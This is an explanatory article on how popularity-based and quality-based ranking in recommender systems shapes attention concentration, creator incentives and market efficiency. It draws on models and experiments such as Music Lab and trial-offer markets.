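# Popularity ranking and quality ranking: effects on creator competition and attention inequality

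## The feedback loop between users, ranking and creators

A recommender system is software that decides which items a user sees and in what order. Shops, video sites, music services and social networks use one because they hold far more items than anyone could look through. Copying a song or video costs almost nothing, so supply is practically unlimited, but people have limited time to spend on them. *Dynamics in Two-Sided Attention Markets* (Zhu, Cheung and Xie, 2025) treats this as a market in which a platform connects users with creators, attention is the scarce good, and prices play no central part.

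A platform can rank items by popularity, showing more of what many people have already bought, downloaded or liked. It can also rank them by quality, showing more of what people tend to accept once they try it, even if few have tried it so far. The two methods often favour the same items, but they differ on good items that few people have found and mediocre ones with an early lead. The ranking influences what people try next, and therefore the figures the platform uses for later rankings. Creators watch those figures when they decide what to make.

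### One turn of the loop

The model of Zhu and colleagues runs in rounds. On a music site with three songs, each by a different creator, the platform starts each round by setting every song's visibility (v), the weight it gives the song when deciding what to show. On a real page, much of that weight comes from position. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) describes position bias, the tendency of items near the top of a list to draw attention out of proportion to their relevance, so that a small difference in score can become a large difference in exposure. The model combines all of this into one number per item, and the numbers add up to 1.

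Users then arrive, and each tries one song. A song's attention share (s) is the probability that the next user tries it. It depends on the song's visibility and, if users follow the crowd, also on its popularity. For now, we assume that users ignore the crowd, so attention share equals visibility. A song's quality (q) is the probability that a user who tries it accepts it, meaning they buy, download or like it.

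This definition of quality is narrow. It counts a song as good even if people download it and soon regret it, and it gives the song the same q for every user, whatever their tastes. *Ranking with Popularity Bias* (Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues, 2023) defines quality more broadly, as whatever determines a user's satisfaction with an item in a given context, independently of the recommender and of other users.

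An item's popularity (φ) is its share of all acceptances so far. Suppose song A has 10 of a site's first 100 downloads, song B has 60 and song C has 30, and their qualities are 0.8, 0.4 and 0.6. The site sets visibility equal to popularity, and 1,000 more people visit. About 100 try A and 80 of them download it, about 600 try B and 240 download it, and about 300 try C and 180 download it. The totals are now 90, 300 and 210, so popularity has changed from 0.10, 0.60 and 0.30 to 0.15, 0.50 and 0.35. A's share rose because its listeners download it twice as often as B's listeners download B, but B still received three times as many new downloads as A.

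In Zhu and colleagues' model, each creator then works out the expected income at every level of quality, subtracts the cost of production, and picks the most profitable level. Real creators do something similar by hand. YouTube points them to the Audience tab of its Analytics tool, where they can see which formats and channels their viewers like, and encourages them to spot shifts in the market and adapt. De Pasquale and colleagues note that creators also move towards formats and topics with a record of high engagement, some of them emotionally charged or sensational. Zhu and colleagues' model doesn't include this behaviour, as its creators choose only quality.

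The platform then recomputes visibility from the new figures, and the next round begins. The model uses one index for both a creator and that creator's current item, so under popularity ranking a new song starts with the visibility its predecessor earned. YouTube, by contrast, says it relies on fresh performance data for each video, though it adds that a steady run of uploads that fail to interest viewers can hurt a channel over time. The pace of the loop can also vary. Zhu and colleagues study creators who wait until users' choices have settled before revising their work, and creators who revise after every batch of users.

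### Four ranking policies

Zhu and colleagues compare four rules for setting visibility. For item j they are:

- Constant ranking: $v_j$ never changes.
- Popularity ranking: $v_j = \phi_j^{\beta} \,/\, \sum_i \phi_i^{\beta}$
- Quality ranking: $v_j = q_j^{\alpha} \,/\, \sum_i q_i^{\alpha}$
- Mixed ranking: $v_j = q_j^{\alpha}\phi_j^{\beta} \,/\, \sum_i q_i^{\alpha}\phi_i^{\beta}$

The denominators only make the weights add up to 1. The exponents β and α set the strength of the policy. In the original formulas each item also carries a fixed multiplier, with which a platform could favour particular items; if all the multipliers are equal they cancel. Applied to the three songs as they stood after the first 100 downloads, the rules yield these visibilities:

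| Policy | Song A (q = 0.8, φ = 0.1) | Song B (q = 0.4, φ = 0.6) | Song C (q = 0.6, φ = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, equal weights | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Popularity, β = 1 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Popularity, β = 2 | 0.02 | 0.78 | 0.20 |
| Quality, α = 1 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| Quality, α = 2 | 0.55 | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| Mixed, α = β = 1 | 0.16 | 0.48 | 0.36 |

An exponent of 0 removes a signal's effect, an exponent of 1 preserves its proportions, and a larger exponent exaggerates them. Zhu and colleagues also allow negative exponents, so that a platform concerned about fairness can demote popular items. With β = −1, song A would get 0.67 and song B 0.11.

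An exponent of 1 changes visibility much more when applied to popularity (β = 1) than to quality (α = 1), because the songs differ more in popularity. The most popular song has six times the popularity of the least popular, while the best song has only twice the quality of the worst. This is also why the mixed ranking in the table still puts B first.

Ranking by quality requires more data than ranking by popularity. Any site that records downloads can rank songs by their download counts. Quality is the share of people who downloaded a song after trying it, so the site also needs to record trials, and an obscure song has few of them. Zhu and colleagues remark that a platform would have to gather enough trial data first, or run a bandit algorithm, which recommends some items of uncertain quality in order to learn about them.

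### What real platforms rank on

No large platform runs any of these formulas in pure form. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) examined X's code in *A Code-Level Audit of X*. Each time a user opens the main feed, the code starts with about 1,700 candidate posts. For each post, a model predicts the probability that the user will engage with it in each of 15 ways, such as liking it or replying. The post's score is a weighted sum of these probabilities, which further factors then adjust. For example, the code by default multiplies the score by 0.75 if the post comes from an account the user does not follow.

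The weights matter a good deal, and the 2025 release that Bekavac and Mayer audited omitted the ones X used. According to Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, the 2023 release weighted a reply at 13.5, a repost at 1.0 and a like at 0.5, and X published new weights in August 2026 that cut the reply weight to 5.0.

A score of this kind falls between the two pure signals. It predicts what one viewer will do with one post, so it is closer to q than to φ, though it varies by viewer and q does not. But past engagement is among the inputs to the prediction, so the score also depends on popularity. Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, a public description of how the company ranks posts, lists among its signals the number of comments on a post, the number of interactions it has received and how many of the viewer's friends liked it. Elsewhere Meta explains that an Instagram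 post will appear higher in a person's feed if many people have interacted with it positively.

YouTube relies more on rates. When it offers viewers a video, it looks at whether they choose or ignore it, how long they watch, and what they report in surveys afterwards. According to YouTube's *Recommendations* page, it also considers the channel's reputation and quality, and uses outside evaluators to judge how an average viewer might perceive the content.

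In terms of the four formulas, these are all mixed rankings, but they are personalized and use many more inputs. The pure policies are still worth studying because it is hard to tell which input caused which effect in a live system. *Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure* (Morini, Pansanella and colleagues, 2026) likewise simulates social media feeds with "deliberately simplified" ranking rules to isolate one strategy at a time. However, a result about pure popularity ranking does not carry over directly to X or Facebook, where popularity is one input among many.

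### Three sources of popularity bias

Popularity bias is the tendency of popular items to receive more exposure, and so more interactions, merely because they are popular. Tennenholtz and colleagues distinguish three causes, including the ranking rule, which people often blame.

The ranking rule can produce the bias even when users do not care what others chose. Tennenholtz and colleagues simulated a ranker that sorts items by the number of past selections, with users who favour both good items and high positions. Depending on early luck, either good or poor items took the top places and kept them. Morini and colleagues removed quality from their simulation by having users pick a post from the feed at random. Under popularity ranking, a post's early reactions still predicted its later exposure almost perfectly, though they carried no information about the post.

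Users' own conformity is another cause, and it would operate even on a platform that ranked nothing. Its strength is called social influence (r). Tennenholtz and colleagues give two reasons for it. A user who cannot judge a video before watching it may use the view count as a rough sign of quality, in which case a misleading count does harm. Or the user may enjoy a song more because friends know it and will talk about it, in which case popularity is part of what the user wants. A platform may be unable to separate the effect of popularity from the effect of quality using only its record of selections.

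Creators also contribute to the feedback loop. A creator whose items sell has more money and practice to put into the next one, while small creators get fewer chances to improve. The popular item may then be better, so the label "bias" fits less well. Tennenholtz and colleagues describe this effect but do not analyse it. They allow that users may gain in the long run if skill grows fast enough with popularity, and may lose if creators with small audiences give up. Zhu and colleagues model a version based on incentives, in which creators with more attention have more reason to invest in quality because more people will try the improved item. Creators can also fake popularity, and De Pasquale and colleagues point out that the rewards of early engagement help explain click farms and bots.

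If a platform stops ranking by popularity, it removes only the first of the three causes of the bias. It could also rank popular items lower, as in the model of Zhu and colleagues, where a negative β offsets users' conformity.

### Measuring concentration and efficiency

Attention concentration, meaning how unevenly attention is divided, has two common measures. The Gini coefficient is familiar from statistics on income. Sort n items from least to most attention, write $x_{(i)}$ for the attention of the i-th, and compute

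$$G = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}(2i-n-1)\,x_{(i)}}{n\sum_{i=1}^{n}x_{(i)}}$$

G is 0 when all items get equal attention. When one item gets all the attention, G is (n − 1)/n, which is close to 1 in a large catalogue but only 0.67 with three items. For attention shares of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, the multipliers in the numerator are −2, 0 and 2, so G = (−0.2 + 0 + 1.2)/3 = 0.33.

The Gini coefficient (G) depends heavily on whether the count includes items that nobody saw. If four posts appear in users' feeds 0, 10, 10 and 10 times, G is 0.25, but without the unseen post it is 0. Morini and colleagues include unseen posts and also report coverage, the share of items that the system recommended at least once, which is 75% in this example. They count appearances in feeds, so their figures describe exposure and not what users went on to try.

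Shannon entropy, the measure that Zhu and colleagues use, runs in the opposite direction: it is high when attention is spread out.

$$H = -\sum_j s_j \ln s_j$$

For the same three shares, H = 0.23 + 0.31 + 0.36 = 0.90. With three items, H ranges from 0, when one item holds all the attention, to ln 3, or about 1.10, when the shares are equal. H is easier to interpret as $e^H$. Here, $e^{0.90}$ is about 2.5, so attention is as concentrated as if 2.5 items shared it equally.

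Researchers use "polarization" in two senses. Zhu and colleagues use it for low entropy, and Morini and colleagues likewise call a very concentrated distribution of visibility "polarized". De Pasquale and colleagues use the word in its usual sense, for opinions that drift towards opposite extremes. Concentration and division can each occur without the other. If everyone listens to the same song, attention is as concentrated as it can be, but nobody is divided. When two hostile news channels each hold half the audience, the audience has split into camps even though entropy is at its maximum for two items. From here on, polarization means only the splitting of content or tastes into opposed groups.

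Market efficiency is the average quality of what users try, weighted by attention share: $\sum_j s_j q_j$. It equals the probability that the next user accepts what he or she tries. For the music site under popularity ranking it is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.50, which matches the 500 downloads from 1,000 trials. For a single round, with users who still ignore the crowd, the policies compare as follows:

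| Policy | Market efficiency | Shannon entropy | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, equal weights | 0.60 | 1.10 | 0.00 |
| Popularity, β = 1 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.33 |
| Quality, α = 1 | 0.64 | 1.06 | 0.15 |
| Mixed, α = β = 1 | 0.54 | 1.01 | 0.21 |

Popularity ranking does badly in every column, but the example puts it at a disadvantage because the best song is the least popular. If songs A and B swap popularity, so that A has 0.6 and B has 0.1, the efficiency of popularity ranking rises to 0.70. This is higher than the 0.64 of quality ranking because the order by popularity now matches the order by quality, and the wider spread of popularity values sends more listeners to the best song. The entropy and Gini coefficient of popularity ranking do not change.

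## How ranking divides attention when quality is fixed

In a single round, a ranking can only pass on whatever lead the songs already have. Over many rounds, that lead can grow, shrink or pass to other songs, and users who follow the crowd add to the effect. This is easiest to see when quality is fixed, so that the same songs compete throughout and no creator revises anything in response to the results.

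### The Music Lab experiment

When a song becomes a hit in a real market, nobody can rerun the year to check whether it would become one again. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, got round this by running several copies of a small music market, known as Music Lab, side by side. Their website offered 48 songs by unknown bands to 14,341 people, most of whom came from a site for teenagers. Visitors could play a song, rate it and then download it.

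The site randomly assigned each visitor to one of nine groups. In the independent group, visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. In the other eight, called worlds, they also saw how many times earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every world started with zero downloads and had the same songs and the same kind of visitors, so any difference between the worlds at the end had to come from chance and from how visitors reacted to one another's downloads.

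Salganik and colleagues ran this design twice. In the first experiment, the songs appeared in a grid, in a new random order for each visitor. In the second, visitors to the eight worlds saw a single column with the most downloaded song at the top. The unsorted experiment thus combines social influence with constant ranking, while the sorted one combines it with a form of popularity ranking. The figures below come from two later papers: *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* (Salganik and Watts, 2009) for listening rates and Gini coefficients, and *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, 2012) for unpredictability.

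| | Unsorted grid | List sorted by downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 7,149 | 7,192 |
| Chance that a visitor plays the most popular song | about 20% | almost 50% |
| Chance that a visitor plays a song of middling popularity | about 7% | about 5% |
| Gini coefficient of downloads, independent group | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Gini coefficient of downloads, eight worlds | 0.28 to 0.42 | 0.45 to 0.56 |
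| Unpredictability, independent group | 0.005 | 0.004 |
| Unpredictability, eight worlds | 0.008 | 0.013 |

Unpredictability measures how much a song's success varies between worlds. If $m_{i,j}$ is song i's share of the downloads in world j, the song's unpredictability is the average of $|m_{i,j} - m_{i,k}|$ over all pairs of worlds, and the market's unpredictability is the average over all songs. For the independent group, the researchers repeatedly split the visitors into random halves and compared them to measure how much variation chance produces without any influence. The values are small because the average share among 48 songs is only 0.021. A value of 0.013 means that the average gap between two worlds was about 60% of an average song's share.

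All eight worlds in each experiment were more unequal than the independent group, and every sorted world was more unequal than the most unequal unsorted one. Unpredictability was about 50% higher in the sorted experiment than in the unsorted one, but this difference is less certain (p ≈ 0.06).

Quality still affected a song's success. Salganik and colleagues measured quality by a song's share of downloads in the independent group. They found that the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Salganik and Watts later calculated that knowing a song's quality improves forecasts only slightly. Predicting an equal share for every song in a sorted world gives a total error of 0.77 across all songs. Full knowledge of the independent group's downloads reduces that error by only 16%, to 0.65.

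The two experiments aren't perfectly comparable. The layout changed from a grid to a column, and the share of women among participants rose from 36% to 74%, although Salganik and Watts see no reason to think this had much effect. More importantly, visitors to the sorted worlds saw both download counts and a ranking based on them. Kristina Lerman and Tad Hogg later ran experiments that separated the two. *Taming the Unpredictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence* (Abeliuk, Berbeglia and colleagues, 2017) reports that Lerman and Hogg found the order of a list can create as much inequality and unpredictability as in Music Lab, even when users see no counts.

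Salganik and Watts also repeated the sorted experiment with 2,930 people recruited by e-mailing participants in an older, unrelated study. This audience was much older, with 63% aged 35 or over, compared with 10% in the original experiment. They each played about twice as many songs but downloaded only 17% of what they played, compared with 40% in the original. With fewer people, the researchers could fill only two worlds and an independent group.

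Inequality in these two worlds was close to that in the original sorted worlds, and again clearly higher than in the independent group. Unpredictability was also higher than in the independent group, but lower than in the original experiment. Salganik and Watts suspect it was lower because people who sample more songs are less likely to miss the good ones. However, a single pair of worlds gives only a rough measure of unpredictability.

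The overall pattern carried over to the new audience much better than the success of particular songs did. "Life's Mystery" finished in the bottom half in six of the eight original sorted worlds but came fifth and sixth in the two new ones. Using the results of an original world to predict a new one would have been slightly less accurate than guessing that every song would get an equal share.

### A model of trying and accepting

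Krumme and colleagues showed that a simple model with two steps per visit can reproduce these results. The visitor first picks a song to try, with a probability that depends on the appeal of its title, its position on the page and its download count. The visitor then downloads it with a fixed probability q, the song's quality. Other people's choices therefore affect which songs a visitor tries, but not whether the visitor downloads a song after trying it.

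They based this split on the finding that a song's appeal and its quality were almost unrelated (R² = 0.012). This evidence is indirect because it comes from the independent group, where nobody saw counts. In the 2009 replication, visitors who saw counts downloaded 19% of the songs they played, against 14% in the independent group. The averages alone don't show whether the counts steered people towards better songs or made them readier to accept what they heard.

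In the model, the probability of trying song j is proportional to $v_j(w a_j + d_j)$, where $a_j$ is the appeal of its title, $d_j$ is its download count and w is the weight of the titles relative to the counts. Krumme and colleagues measured everything except w from the data and chose w to fit the observed results. The best value was 900 for the unsorted experiment and 200 for the sorted one, which means the 48 titles together carried as much weight as that many downloads. A world collected roughly 1,000 downloads, so by the end the counts mattered about as much as the titles in the unsorted experiment and five times as much in the sorted one.

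With these weights, the simulated Gini coefficients were 0.40 for the unsorted worlds and 0.52 for the sorted ones, compared with observed averages of 0.35 and 0.51. The simulated values for unpredictability were also close. Krumme and colleagues then extended the sorted simulation from 2,500 plays to 100,000. The Gini coefficient rose to 0.69, while unpredictability fell only from 0.012 to 0.008. Without social influence, unpredictability in the same simulation fell to almost zero. Luck averages out over many visitors when they choose independently, but here the effects of early luck persisted because earlier choices influenced later ones.

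As downloads pile up, the titles stop mattering and only popularity is left. Maldonado, Van Hentenryck and colleagues (2015), in *Popularity Signals in Trial-Offer Markets with Social Influence and Position Bias*, study this longer run and let the strength of social influence vary. A user tries item j with probability

$$s_j = \frac{v_j\,\phi_j^{\,r}}{\sum_i v_i\,\phi_i^{\,r}}$$

and then accepts it with probability $q_j$. Economists call this a trial-offer market. The exponent r works like β: at r = 0 users ignore the crowd, and at r = 0.5 an item with four times the popularity of an equally visible rival gets twice the attention. A site has some control over r, because it can choose what to display: showing the square root of the download count instead of the count itself would correspond to r = 0.5. Zhu and colleagues use the same rule for the users in their two-sided model.

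### Where popularity settles

A user who tries an item and rejects it leaves the counts as they were, so only acceptances matter for what happens next. The probability that the next acceptance goes to item j is

$$p_j = \frac{v_j q_j\,\phi_j^{\,r}}{\sum_i v_i q_i\,\phi_i^{\,r}}$$

If $p_j$ is larger than the item's current popularity, its popularity tends to rise, and if it is smaller, it tends to fall. Popularity is therefore at rest when $p_j = \phi_j$ for every item. Dividing both sides by $\phi_j^{\,r}$ leaves $\phi_j^{\,1-r}$ on one side and $v_j q_j$, divided by a sum that is the same for all items, on the other. So

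$$\phi_j \propto (q_j v_j)^{\frac{1}{1-r}}$$

Maldonado and colleagues prove that if r is between 0 and 1 and visibility is fixed, popularity converges to this equilibrium with probability 1. Early leads don't affect the outcome, as long as every item starts with some popularity. Every item keeps a positive share, and items with a higher $q_j v_j$ end up ahead of those with a lower value.

The proof also shows how early luck wears off. The quantity $\phi_j^{\,1-r}/(q_j v_j)$ is the same for all items at equilibrium. Away from equilibrium it differs between items, and the differences shrink roughly in proportion to $N^{-(1-r)}$, where N is the total number of acceptances. Reducing a difference to a tenth takes a hundred times as many acceptances at r = 0.5 and ten thousand times as many at r = 0.75. In the simulations of Maldonado and colleagues with five songs, popularity had settled after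 about 10,000 visits when r was 0.5 or lower, but on a site whose users follow the crowd more closely, luck in the first week could affect popularity for a very long time.

There is another way to read the equilibrium. *Stability and Efficiency of Personalised Cultural Markets* (2023) shows that it maximises a weighted sum of the market's efficiency and the diversity of its popularity shares, with diversity measured by Shannon entropy. If efficiency is put in logarithms, a sum with this property is

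$$\sum_j \phi_j \ln(q_j v_j) + (1-r)\,H(\phi)$$

Users' choices together maximise this sum, though no one in the market is trying to. The weight on diversity is 1 − r, so the more users follow the crowd, the less diversity remains. At r = 1 the diversity term disappears, and the sum is largest when one item gets all the attention.

### Two songs under different policies

Suppose a site has only two songs, A with quality 0.8 and B with quality 0.6, and r = 0.5. The exponent 1/(1 − r) is then 2.

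Under constant ranking with equal visibility, popularity settles in proportion to q². The ratio of A to B is 0.64 to 0.36, so A gets 64% of the downloads and B gets 36%.

Under quality ranking with α = 0.25, visibility is proportional to $q^{0.25}$. Because quality is fixed, visibility is also fixed, so the equilibrium formula applies directly. The product of quality and visibility is proportional to $q^{1.25}$, and squaring it gives $q^{2.5}$. Attention therefore splits about 67% to 33%.

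Under popularity ranking, visibility changes with popularity, so $\phi_j^{\,\beta}$ replaces $v_j$ before solving for the equilibrium. This gives $\phi_j \propto q_j\,\phi_j^{\,\beta}\phi_j^{\,r}$, so $\phi_j \propto q_j^{1/(1-r-\beta)}$. With β = 0.25, the exponent $1/(1-r-\beta)$ is 4, and the shares are about 76% and 24%. If the site starts with equal visibility and lets downloads settle before each update, A's share rises from 64% to 70%, then 73%, then 75%, and approaches 76%.

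The same steps give an exponent of (1 + α)/(1 − r − β) for mixed ranking. The table also lists each policy's attention shares, which are less uneven than popularity because A converts a larger fraction of its trials into downloads.

| Policy | Popularity proportional to | Popularity, A : B | Attention, A : B | Market efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | $q^{2}$ | 64 : 36 | 57 : 43 | 0.714 |
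| Quality, α = 0.25 | $q^{2.5}$ | 67 : 33 | 61 : 39 | 0.721 |
| Popularity, β = 0.25 | $q^{4}$ | 76 : 24 | 70 : 30 | 0.741 |
| Mixed, α = β = 0.25 | $q^{5}$ | 81 : 19 | 76 : 24 | 0.752 |

Popularity ranking concentrates attention much more than quality ranking of the same strength, because each increase in A's popularity gives A more visibility, which increases its popularity again, while the ratio of the two qualities stays at 4 to 3. A site would have to raise α to 1 to get the same division from quality ranking.

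Popularity ranking is also more efficient here, but only while r + β is below 1. Popularity ranking of strength β has the same effect on the equilibrium as users following the crowd more closely, with r + β in place of r. While that sum is below 1, the better song still ends up more popular, but popularity exaggerates the differences in quality.

### Quality ranking and monopoly

As r approaches 1, the exponent 1/(1 − r) grows without limit. At r = 0.9, even constant ranking would give song A 95% of the downloads. The formula breaks down at r = 1, and Van Hentenryck, Abeliuk and colleagues establish what happens in that case in *On the Optimality and Predictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence* (2018). An earlier version of the result appeared in *Aligning Popularity and Quality in Online Cultural Markets* (2016).

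Quality ranking puts the best item in the most visible position, the second best in the next, and so on. If r = 1 and no two items have the same quality, the popularity of the best item converges to 100% with probability 1. The same result holds when visibility is proportional to $q^{\alpha}$ with $\alpha \geq 0$, because the best item again has the highest visibility and the visibilities never change.

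The proof treats the market as an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each song. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back, and adds $q_j v_j$ new balls of the same colour. With the right number of balls at the start, the chance of drawing a colour equals the chance that the next download goes to that song. Drawing a good song's colour adds more balls than drawing a bad song's, and mathematicians already knew that in an urn with two such colours, the one with the larger additions eventually makes up nearly all the balls.

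With r = 1 and constant ranking, the higher-quality song eventually gets nearly all the downloads, however few it started with, much as a savings account with a higher interest rate eventually outgrows one with a larger first deposit. For songs A and B, B's downloads grow roughly as A's downloads to the power 0.75, the ratio of their qualities. By the time A's count has grown 10,000-fold, B's has grown about 1,000-fold. Quality ranking with α = 1 lowers the power to 0.56, so B's count grows only about 180-fold for the same growth in A's.

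For a market with many songs, Van Hentenryck and colleagues imagine lowering the quality of every song except the worst to that of the second worst. This can only help the worst song, since its rivals are weaker. But its share still goes to zero, because the market has just two kinds of song, so its share must also go to zero in the original market. They then drop that song and repeat the argument until only the best is left.

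If two songs are exactly equal in quality and visibility, neither grows faster, so the argument fails. Their shares still settle, but at a random split that would differ in a rerun. Two songs of almost equal quality will behave much the same way for a long time before the better one gains a clear lead.

In simulations with 50 songs and 20,000 visits, the theorem's prediction appeared early. When quality and appeal were unrelated, the best song had the most downloads in all 400 runs under quality ranking, and its total varied little. When songs were ranked by downloads, the results varied widely.

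Van Hentenryck and colleagues also prove that under quality ranking at r = 1, the expected number of downloads per visit never falls as the market develops. In this setting, then, showing people the counts helps them. Maldonado and colleagues found that neither part of this good news is guaranteed when r is below 1:

- Showing counts can make things worse. In their example, two songs have qualities of 1 and 0.4, and their titles attract visitors in the ratio 1 to 0.3. Without counts, 86% of visits end in a download. With counts and r = 0.5, the figure is 83%, because the titles were a better guide than the counts.
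- Quality ranking may not be the best order. They take one excellent song, a poor one and a terrible one, with qualities of 1, 0.261 and 0.002, and set r = 0.3. Ranking by quality gives an efficiency of 0.80. Moving the terrible song up to second place raises it to 0.92, because almost nobody follows the crowd to a song that nobody downloads, and the excellent song loses fewer listeners.

The second example is extreme, but it shows that quality ranking is efficient at r = 1 because it creates a monopoly. The best item wins regardless of what happened early on, which makes the outcome predictable and benefits the average user. But every other item's share goes to zero, so attention is as concentrated as it can be.

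### When early luck decides

When r = 1, any popularity ranking (β > 0) raises r + β above 1, and the equilibrium formula then gives the better song the smaller share. With β = 0.25, the exponent is 1/(1 − 1.25) = −4, so the better song, A, would balance at 24% and B at 76%.

This balance is a tipping point. If B has less than 76% of the downloads, A's share tends to grow towards 100%. If B has more than 76%, B's share tends to grow instead, even though it is the worse song. Suppose each song starts with one download and the site updates visibility after every download. If the next three people all download B, it has four of the five downloads, or 80%, which puts it above the tipping point. Chance can still reverse such a small lead, but this becomes less likely as downloads accumulate.

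When r is above 1, users follow the crowd more than proportionally. Maldonado and colleagues prove that the equilibrium in which every item has a share is then always unstable, whatever fixed ranking is used. The market typically ends in a monopoly under any such ranking, and which item wins depends on the starting point and the first few downloads. So quality ranking makes the winner predictable at r = 1, but when r is above 1, a lucky mediocre song can still beat a better one.

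Real sites, like the sorted version of Music Lab, put items in order instead of giving them weights proportional to popularity. As in the simulation by Tennenholtz and colleagues, ordering can lock in an early lead, even at much lower values of r. Suppose the top position has a visibility of 0.7 and the bottom one 0.3, with r = 0.5 as in the worked example. If A is on top, it settles at 91% of the downloads. If B is on top, it settles at 75%, so it stays there. Even with r = 0, B would get 64% of the downloads in the top position. The best song is sure to end up on top only if the difference in quality is larger than the difference in visibility between positions.

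In *The Benefits of Social Influence in Optimized Cultural Markets*, Abeliuk, Berbeglia and colleagues (2015) criticize sorting a list by downloads because it uses social influence twice, through the counts and through the order. They propose performance ranking instead. For each visitor, the site works out which order would make a download most likely, taking into account quality, appeal, position and the counts so far. It estimates quality from ten initial trials of each song and improves the estimate as people use the site.

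In the simulations, performance ranking led to far more downloads and less unpredictability than the sorted list. It also led to more inequality, because it directed most people to the best song. When the best songs had the least attractive titles, performance ranking no longer produced the same winner every time, but the winner was always one of the four best songs. Under the sorted list, much weaker songs could become hits.

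### The science-stories experiment

These comparisons between ranking rules came from formulas and simulations. In 2017, Abeliuk and colleagues tested ranking rules on people, using science news instead of music. They took ten stories from *Science* magazine's lists of the breakthroughs of 2013 and 2014, and recruited 1,621 unpaid participants through Google ads. Each participant saw a list of headlines with short summaries, chose one story to read, and decided whether to recommend it.

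The researchers compared four ways of presenting the list:

- random order, with no information about other people's recommendations
- order of popularity, with a bar next to each story showing how many recommendations it had
- order of quality, with the bars
- order of quality, without the bars

Each condition had four separate worlds of about 100 people. A story's quality (q) was the share of its readers who recommended it. The researchers updated q after every action, using pooled data from all 16 worlds.

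| Policy | Average share of the most recommended story | Gini coefficient of recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Popularity, with bars | 50% | 0.57 |
| Quality, with bars | 35% | 0.52 |
| Quality, without bars | 27% | 0.45 |
| Random, without bars | 19% | 0.35 |

Popularity ranking was significantly less predictable than quality ranking with bars (p < 0.01). Under popularity ranking, a different story came first in each of the four worlds. Two of these winners were low-quality stories, one about the origin of birds and the other about a type of particle, and each was the first story anyone recommended in its world. Under quality ranking with bars, only two stories ever came first, one about brain-like computer chips and one about sleep, and both were of similarly high quality.

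Popularity matched quality more closely under quality ranking, as the model predicts. Quality ranking also produced somewhat less inequality than popularity ranking, but the lists with bars were still more unequal than those without. Random order was the most equal. Its low unpredictability is a little misleading, because a different story came first in each of its worlds too, but with leads too small to affect the measure much.

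The experiment also provides better evidence that the crowd affects what people try but not what they accept. Abeliuk and colleagues found that the share of readers who recommended a given story did not differ significantly across list positions or across the four policies. But the top position attracted about 30% of clicks when stories were in random order, and about 40% when people could also see the bars.

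With four worlds per policy, the experiment could detect only large differences in unpredictability. Quality ranking with bars did not differ significantly from random order or from quality ranking without bars, though the difference from random order was close to significant (p = 0.066). The researchers estimate that they would have needed 16 worlds per policy for that comparison and 50 for the other.

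The design also favoured quality ranking. Popularity ranking used only the recommendations made in its own world, from about 100 people. Quality ranking used those from all 1,621 people, and at any moment the order was the same in every world that used it. This alone would make those worlds more alike, even if ranking by quality had no advantage. A real platform has only one world to learn from, so with 100 visitors and ten stories it would have had about ten readers per story. The stories also differed little in quality, with between about 35% and 50% of readers recommending each one. An order based on so few readers would have depended a good deal on luck.

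## When popularity is a good guide to quality

Platforms often lack the data to rank by quality, so many rank by popularity instead, assuming that better items get more clicks. How well this works depends on how users choose. This section again assumes that the items and their qualities are fixed.

*Ranking-based rich-get-richer processes* (Analytis, Gelastopoulos and Stojic, 2019) is about lists sorted by popularity. Reddit, for example, used to order comments by upvotes, and Google Scholar articles by citations. In the model, an item's popularity is its number of clicks so far. A user looks at an item with a probability that depends on its position and, if it is relevant, clicks on it with probability q, the item's quality. Analytis and colleagues prove that the order eventually stops changing. The final order can be any in which the chance of a look, multiplied by quality, falls at every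 step down the list.

Popularity is a better guide to quality when users look further down the list. For example, suppose three songs have qualities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. If users look at the three positions with probabilities of 1, 0.7 and 0.5, the ranking can settle permanently in only two of the six possible orders: the correct one, and the one that swaps the top two songs. If the probabilities are 1, 0.4 and 0.15, it can settle in any of the six, even with the worst song first and the best one last.

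### The exploration-cost model

Few people have time to look very far. Ciampaglia, Nematzadeh and colleagues (2018), in *How algorithmic popularity bias hinders or promotes quality*, asked whether users with limited attention can do better by relying partly on popularity. In their model, a user goes by popularity with probability b and by quality with probability 1 − b. The chance of choosing item i is

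$$P_i = (1-b)\,\frac{q_i}{\sum_j q_j} + b\,\frac{r_i^{-c}}{\sum_j r_j^{-c}}$$

where $r_i$ is the item's popularity rank, with 1 for the most popular. (The original paper calls b and c β and α, but those letters already stand for the strengths of the ranking policies.) The exponent c is the exploration cost. When it is high, users who go by popularity consider only the top few items. With 1,000 items, the leader gets 0.1% of these users' choices at c = 0, 13% at c = 1 and 83% at c = 3.

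Ciampaglia and colleagues gave each of 1,000 items a random quality between 0 and 1 and simulated 100 million choices. They repeated this 100 times for each combination of b (from 0 to 1) and c (from 0 to 3). They measured the average quality of the chosen items and how closely the popularity ranking matched the quality ranking.

If everyone goes by quality (b = 0), the average quality is 2/3. It is above 1/2 because better items get proportionally more choices. If everyone goes by popularity (b = 1), quality never affects the result and the average is 1/2. Between these extremes, the result depends on c:

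- When c is below 1, any reliance on popularity lowers average quality. At c = 0, users who go by popularity are really choosing at random, which only adds noise.
- When c is around 1, some reliance on popularity helps, and average quality is highest at b ≈ 0.3.
- When c is 3, the results are noisier, but the best value of b is again 0.

Popularity can help because users who choose in proportion to quality aren't very selective. They still choose an item of quality 0.5 half as often as a perfect one. If the popularity ranking were completely accurate, users who followed it at c = 1 would get an average quality of about 0.87.

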